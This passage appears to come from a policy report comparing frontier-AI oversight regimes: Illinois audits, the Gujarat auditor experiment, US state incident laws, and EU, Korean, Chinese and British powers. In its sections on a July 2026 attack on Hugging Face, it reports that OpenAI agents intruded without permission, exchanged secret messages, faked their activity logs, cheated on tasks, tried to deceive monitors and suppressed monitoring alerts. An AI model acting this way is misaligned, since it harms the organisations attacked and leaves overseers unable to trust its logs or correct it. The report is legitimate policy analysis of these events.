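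Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm might therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

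The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. It is unclear whether "materials" include the model itself, but these security rules suggest that legislators were thinking mainly of documents. An auditor who wanted to use the model would have to argue that this was necessary, for example to check that a promised safeguard was switched on.

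The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts
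- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report.

### What the state gets to see

Law firms differ on what the developer must send to the state. Levi and colleagues describe a redacted copy, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley writes that the developer must provide "the audit report" and does not mention redactions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a copy that the developer provides on request.

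The statute requires the developer to send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General without waiting for a request. A separate clause lets both offices ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper is therefore correct that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

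An earlier version of the bill would have let the state see much more of the report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have given the two offices access on request "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". A second amendment let the developer make its own redactions instead, and a Senate committee backed it by 13 votes to 0 on 20 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). The second amendment also delayed the first audits from 2027 to 2028, but it was stricter in other respects because it added the rules on auditors' competence, financial interests and pay.

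The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the need for secrecy allows. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a "compliant document", and a report with too many redactions could count as such a failure. But officials would have to judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted text, unless they obtained the full report during a lawsuit or the developer volunteered it. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to have one sometimes.

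### A sound audit of an unsafe model

The Illinois statute requires an auditor to establish whether the developer assessed risks as it promised in its framework. It does not require the auditor to reassess those risks, so Crowell & Moring overstates the audits' scope when it describes them as "examining model risks and mitigations".

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model on 200 questions about dangerous viruses, and to add safeguards if the model gets more than 80% right. One model gets 62%, a senior manager approves its release and the developer publishes an accurate summary. An auditor goes through the records, finds that the developer did everything it promised and passes it. Then a team of biologists tests the same model for three weeks. They give it search tools, divide the work into small steps and get expert-level help with making a virus more dangerous.

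The auditor would struggle to call the developer's weak test a breach. Section 10 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but doesn't specify the thresholds or how hard the tests must be. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates standards and best practices. This gives the auditor some basis for criticism, but there are few agreed standards.

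A developer with a harmless model could still fail its audit if it changed its framework and did not publish the new version within 30 days.

Compliance audits are still worth having because without them, outsiders mostly have to trust a company's account of what it does in private. An auditor with access to internal records could find that the company skipped a test to meet a launch date, or that the executive responsible for safety had no power to delay a release. Cooley sees the Illinois law as a step from having companies document their processes to having them prove that the processes work.

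Audits risk making developers promise less. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, which, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, creates liability wherever practice falls short of published commitments. A company's lawyers might respond by replacing "we will test for three weeks" with "we will test as appropriate", which would make compliance easier to certify but the commitment harder to enforce.

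### Outside evaluation in the EU, and the audit New York dropped

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. In return, they get deep access, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

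A provider is exempt from using outside evaluators if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it could not find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce, because the shortage benefits a provider that does not search very hard. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommended making outside assessment the default and allowing an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified.

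Outside evaluation is also intermittent. The Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires providers to carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. Between full assessments they can use "lighter-touch" tests, which do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation.

New York nearly had compulsory audits before Illinois. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their safety and security protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Developers would have had to publish a redacted report and keep their own copy for the life of the model plus five years, a period that Illinois later adopted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act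 in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, and the final version does not require audits. Advocates had also pushed for audits in California without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

| | Illinois audit | Outside evaluation under the EU Code | New York's original audit |
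|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | The model's systemic risks | The developer's safety and security protocols |
| Timing | Every year from 2028 | At least before release, with two exemptions | Every year |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Part of a voluntary code | Dropped before it took effect |
| Who hires the outsider | The developer | The provider | The developer |

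The Illinois audit would probably miss the dangerous model in the virus example, while an EU evaluation might catch it. But an evaluator who only tests the model might not notice that the company had ignored its own rules on who approves a release.

### The developer chooses and pays

In all three schemes, the audited company hires its own auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but it does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Because there are so few large frontier developers, losing one client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income.

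The ban on financial interests is also hard to interpret because the Act does not define "financial interest". It might cover an auditor that sells the developer other services, such as security consulting or model testing. Read literally, it could even disqualify a firm that owns a few shares in Google's parent company.

Developers also have a reason to prefer a mild report because, according to Cooley, audit findings can serve as a "roadmap" for regulators and as evidence in court. A company has to publish its auditor's criticisms, at least in redacted form, and the Attorney General may then use them against it.

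Other industries have the same problem. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no case in which a government had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. When the US Congress tightened the rules for auditing public companies in 2002, it did not make companies change their auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the financial regulator supported the idea.

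### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of environmental auditing in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed an annual audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

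On paper, this system had stronger safeguards than the Illinois law. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years and could decertify auditors for false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements.

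The experiment covered all 473 factories in two regions that were eligible for these audits, and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
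- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading for each pollutant with the re-check:

d = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) / standard deviation of the re-check readings

They averaged d across the pollutants, giving air and water equal weight. A score of zero meant the two sets of readings matched, and a negative score meant the auditor reported less pollution than the re-checkers found. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus scheme did not raise the total cost.

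Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.3 standard deviations too low, and 29% of them falsely showed a factory as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to look odd. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far above the limit.

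Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firms reported more truthfully when their clients could not choose them and somebody might check their work, so the reform did not work simply by bringing in more honest auditors.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the four changes together, so they cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, since a factory could still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings.

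The reason for the bias does carry over to AI audits, because an auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has much the same incentive as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. Gujarat certified its auditors and could strike them off, but this did not solve the problem. Illinois does neither, and the Act contains no penalties for auditors.

The remedy is harder to copy for AI audits, because whether a developer has "substantially complied" is partly a matter of opinion, and two honest auditors could disagree. With a chimney, a second team can measure the sulphur dioxide ten days later and compare the two numbers. A second auditor of an AI developer could still recheck the facts, such as whether a safety test took place before the release and whether the published result matches the logs. Paying auditors for accuracy would work best if the pay depended only on such facts.

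Another way to check auditors is to plant a fault and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes such a contract. A regulator could have a developer insert a few false entries in its test records, then look for them in the auditor's report. The developer would have to cooperate and keep the secret from its auditor, so this would suit an occasional trial better than routine use.

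The number of companies being audited also matters. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served hundreds of factories, so the researchers could assign firms at random and learn a lot from re-checking a 20% sample. With only a few developers to audit, a 20% sample would mean about one re-check a year. Re-checking part of every audit would make more sense. Random assignment could also give a developer's secrets to an audit firm that works for its main competitor, so somebody would have to exclude such pairings first.

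The Gujarat factories also had a strong reason to respond to honest reports. An Illinois developer faces a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Publishing the findings may be a stronger incentive, since customers, investors and other regulators will be able to read them.

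### Standards, licences and a shortage of auditors

In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the professional rules for auditing a company's financial statements. Their rules on matters such as evidence and independence are useful in any audit, but they do not cover how to judge whether a developer's test for dangerous biological knowledge was adequate. The Act gives no state body the job of writing standards for judging AI tests, so the first auditors will have to work out many of these with the companies that pay them.

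Few firms have expertise in both auditing and AI safety. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of qualified candidates to be small at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may have no formal audit experience or lack the required independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the work by 2028. Demand may grow quickly. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

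Licensing is the most common proposal for improving quality. A draft federal bill would have the government license the organisations that audit developers, and a new Virginia law requires officials to study a similar scheme, according to DLA Piper. In Europe, interface wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators. Licensing could keep out incompetent firms, and auditors would risk losing their licences as well as their clients. But Gujarat's auditors already had to be certified, and their reports were still unreliable. Licensing would probably need regular re-checks so that the licensing body could identify auditors who should lose their licences.

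Assigning auditors to developers would address the conflict of interest more directly. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could extend that fee to cover audits and have a state office choose and pay the auditors. The office would need enough expertise to choose well, and developers would object to giving their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not picked.

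### Cost and paperwork

Cost is a weak objection to auditing companies of this size. Even a $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered. The greater burden may be on safety staff, who would have to gather records and answer questions while also testing new models. That burden would grow if other states required separate audits with slightly different rules. A high price also weakens enforcement, because a developer might find a $1 million penalty cheaper than a thorough audit, at least the first time.

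The more serious objection is that audits can become a formality. In Gujarat, the regulator gave the audit reports only a cursory review because it did not trust them. Factory owners then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on them. The same could happen in Illinois if developers write vague frameworks, auditors confirm that the developers followed them, and officials receive reports with the important pages blacked out.

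Auditors could reduce this risk by repeating a sample of the developer's own safety tests, which would check the paperwork against the model. The Act neither requires nor forbids this, so a developer that wants a credible audit can voluntarily give auditors the access to run these tests. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early.

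## What powers do other governments have over model developers?

No federal law in the United States puts an office in charge of model developers. California, New York and Illinois can make the largest AI developers report risks and incidents, but none can demand to test a model. China can keep a chatbot from the public until its provider has passed a security assessment. South Korea can inspect a developer's records, although its fines are very small. Britain tests models only with the developer's agreement.

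### Three states, one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. All three laws put their main duties on large frontier developers, which they define by the same thresholds of 10^26 operations of compute and $500 million in revenue. A company that passes only the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and has fewer duties.

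The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

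In California, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) but do not register with it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can report incidents through the same secure portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

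An incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Under SB 53, the office cannot demand more. The office can make rules only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, and no such standard existed when New York adopted a similar clause in March 2026. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

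California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking the fine.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Verification is currently weak because the office that receives the companies' claims has no means of checking them.

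New York's new office looks more like a regulator. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of the office's costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This is a registration requirement rather than a licensing system. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or when the ownership changes.

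The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding. The office can also write rules to implement the Act, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", and may ask for more information after an incident. The Act has no whistleblower protections, though California and Illinois both provide them.

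Illinois assigns oversight of model developers to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which consults the attorney general. Large developers must file an ownership disclosure every year and pay fees, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. They must report incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The disclosure requirement begins in January 2027, and the requirements to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit begin in 2028.

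Illinois also sets stricter terms for accepting federal rules in place of its own. California and New York would let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. In Illinois, the federal standard would also have to match the state's requirements on risk assessment and audits, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
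| Responsible bodies | Commission, through the AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency management agency; attorney general |
| Registration | Notice within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP | None | Ownership disclosure every two years | Ownership disclosure every year |
| Reports received | Incidents, safety frameworks, model reports | Incidents, summaries of internal-use risks | Incidents, summaries of internal-use risks | Incidents, summaries of internal-use risks; redacted audits from 2028 |
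| Incident deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline in Article 55 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Rule-making | Procedural regulations and guidelines | Only to accept equivalent federal incident rules | Broad, including extra reporting duties | Can accept equivalent federal standards that also require audits |
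| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to test a model | Yes | No | No | No |

A company with a turnover of €30 billion can be fined up to €900 million in the EU, but only up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. Both states can also charge $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the laws cover.

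### The attack that nobody had to report

The first big test of this template came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before two of the three laws had taken effect. California did not treat the attack as something OpenAI had to report.

All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It can be any of the following:

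- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's weights, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

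Under this definition, a developer would not have to tell the state that thieves had copied the weights of its frontier model, as long as nobody was hurt.

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through that clause's conditions soon after OpenAI's disclosure. It was then unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and had not designed the test to bring out deception. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

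The case for deception has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, METR's August report found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers three types of conduct, one of which is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and about 700 agents had just carried one out together. It seems reasonable to conclude that the risk was higher than people had thought. The counterargument is that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and legislators can hardly have meant to make every improvement reportable.

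California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its findings, but the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

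Outsiders cannot easily find out whether a developer has broken California's SB 53. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had done so with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. The summary will also contain little if few incidents meet the law's definition.

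Arnold and Llerena would first widen the definition of an incident to cover unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures before anyone gets hurt. They also want state offices to have investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every question a future incident will raise. In the Hugging Face case, the obvious questions were how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings. New York's office could probably require answers to such questions by rule. It is less clear that it could widen the definition, which is in the Act itself.

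They see a further problem with reports on internal use. If a law requires a summary of each risk assessment but sets no minimum for the assessments, a company that does fewer of them, or does them badly, has less to disclose. The three state laws reduce this problem by requiring a framework that covers risks from internal use. But the developer writes the framework and so decides how much assessment to promise.

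### What California wants to change

OpenAI now says that SB 53 is too weak, although in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

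On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked them to consider placing independent verifiers inside developers' labs, having outsiders check the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, and extending incident reports to cover loss of control.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the agencies' report, published in mid-November, proposes cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, expanding the types of incident that developers must report, and protecting contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state would set minimum safety standards and license the organisations that test models against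 them, and might also assign these testers to developers. It would also gain the power to order emergency shutdowns.

The testers would have to give California their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would go well beyond Illinois, where developers send the state redacted audit reports. California would still not test models itself, but it could take away the testers' licences.

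None of this is legally binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably sign or veto them.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September create a compulsory register for firms that audit AI systems for compliance with state law, and a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a registered auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The state can remove a firm from the register for breaking the rules. Developers do not have to hire any of these auditors. Their main incentive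 to do so is that a court can take an audit into account if somebody sues over harm from a model.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack that the state's emergency office had found was not reportable. The case relies on older, more general laws, and shows how much a state can do without a specialised AI regulator.

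Bonta makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that the company made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

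The unfair competition claim may be the easier one to argue, because the state can compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what the company's own records show. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI trained and tested models that it knew cheated on tasks and tried to deceive their monitors. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

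The public nuisance claim is harder to support. The agents attacked particular organisations, not the public at large, so the state relies heavily on the danger to everyone else who uses the internet and argues that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Californian courts have applied public nuisance law to products before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint that they knew to be dangerous. But that lead was already in people's homes, while much of the harm in Bonta's case has not happened.

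The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order would go much further than the fines that the attorney general can seek under SB 53. Bonta also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those cases as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted every misleading statement to every customer, the total could be far higher.

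That figure of 80 also shows what an investigation can obtain. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) dates the subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK dates it to October. His office says the company has still not answered its detailed questions. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get answers, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

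OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports on the attack, and cooperated with the attorney general. No court has ruled on either claim.

A coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, is also demanding more transparency from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

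Lawsuits are a limited form of oversight because they come after the damage, can take years and normally reach one company at a time. An attorney general also has to persuade a judge who may know nothing about AI. Still, California made more progress with its subpoena than with its reporting law, and did so within a few months.

### Federal law and pre-emption

The nearest federal equivalent to the AI Office is CAISI, which tests models for the US government under agreements with developers but cannot compel them to take part. In his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told several departments and security agencies to take a more active role in addressing AI risks. According to Wilson Sonsini, the order kept to the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation with companies.

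The Trump administration has been more forceful towards the states. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which provides for possible lawsuits against states and aims to check "the most onerous and excessive" of their AI laws. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act about a week later.

Cancelling a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it. Congress has considered pre-emption, which would replace state rules with federal ones or block them, but the idea has met strong resistance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

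As of late November 2026, the state laws stood and Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. The Great American AI Act, which proposes audits of developers, is only a draft. In July, the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The firm thought the Illinois law might be more open to challenge because it requires audits.

Federal rules also looked unlikely in the near future. Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In late September, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. In its statement on SB 53, OpenAI had described state laws as a possible basis for a national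 standard.

There is a good argument that this should be a federal job. Arnold and Llerena write that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. A single federal standard would also save developers from filing slightly different reports in three states. But if Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers would not have to report most of the risks discussed here to anyone in the United States.

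SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency that bought a model under strict secrecy terms might therefore be able to exempt the developer from some reporting duties, even without a new law.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above a compute threshold, which the government has set at 10^26 operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report these measures to the ministry. Large foreign companies need a representative in Korea.

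If Korea's ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents and send officials into the company's offices to inspect its records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. The EU's AI Office has no such right of entry when it investigates a model. But Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is negligible for a large developer, so the ministry has to rely on the company wanting to stay on good terms with it. The Act also has no clear equivalent of the EU's official evaluations.

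China intervenes earlier, before a service launches. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the provider of a service open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this applies to most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews the application, and a provider that fails cannot lawfully offer the service to the public.

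The Chinese technical standard TC260-003, from 2024, sets out how the assessment works. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.

The standard deals mostly with the content a model generates, so passing it is weak evidence of whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. Its list of risks starts with content that threatens state power or the socialist system, followed by risks such as discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

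Once a service is running, Article 19 of the measures requires the provider to cooperate with inspections, explain its training data and algorithms, and give officials technical support. The authorities can suspend the service if the provider breaks the rules. This is much more power than any American state has over a model on the market. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would probably not cover an unreleased Chinese model that escaped from a laboratory test. The same gap could weaken the EU's case over the July incidents.

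### Britain, and the argument about voluntary access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department and has no statutory powers over developers. It cannot require them to hand over models or documents or to answer questions, and it cannot fine those that refuse. The government said in July 2024 that it intended to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still depends on agreements with them.

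Although the UK's AISI lacks legal powers, it has often had more access to models than regulators that have them. It tested Claude Mythos Preview before release, while the European Commission still had no access in May 2026. In the US, CAISI has also received models with reduced safeguards under its agreements with developers.

Supporters of voluntary testing argue, plausibly, that a developer gains from having skilled government testers find a dangerous fault before release and risks little if the testers cannot fine it. Its engineers can talk openly about what worries them. When a regulator sends a formal demand, lawyers are likely to check every sentence of the reply, and the company has a reason to provide only what the law requires. Testers who work by agreement can also change their methods as models change, without waiting for new legislation.

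The comparison with Brussels is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because in May the Commission had no power to compel Anthropic either. Anthropic preferred one voluntary arrangement to another, perhaps because AISI had more experience and better security. The case cannot show that compulsory testing produces less than voluntary testing, because the AI Office has not yet announced any official evaluation.

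The developer decides which outsiders get access and can also decide what they may look at, as METR and its partner Redwood Research found when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. At the company's request, they agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. According to Mission Local, this left open what OpenAI had known and when. The investigators still learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, which OpenAI had agreed to let them study.

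Testers who need continued access to a developer's models have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the labs. A government institute is not paid by the companies it tests, but it also needs their goodwill. AISI would have no legal remedy if a developer withdrew its cooperation after an embarrassing result.

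Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure can also put firms that come forward at a disadvantage, because they face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A legal duty on all firms to disclose would remove that disadvantage, as long as it covered the events that matter.

Agreements therefore seem better suited to learning what a cooperative company's model can do than to establishing what the company did wrong, when its interests conflict with the investigator's. After the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the July incidents fell short, the AI Office could send questions that the companies had to answer, whereas AISI could only have asked them again.

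## Can an office stop a dangerous model quickly?

In an emergency, the European Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. In theory, it could do this within days. It has not announced any such order, and the power has a weak legal basis, which a provider would probably challenge in court. An order would also do little about copies people have already downloaded, or about a model that only its developer uses.

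### The emergency power

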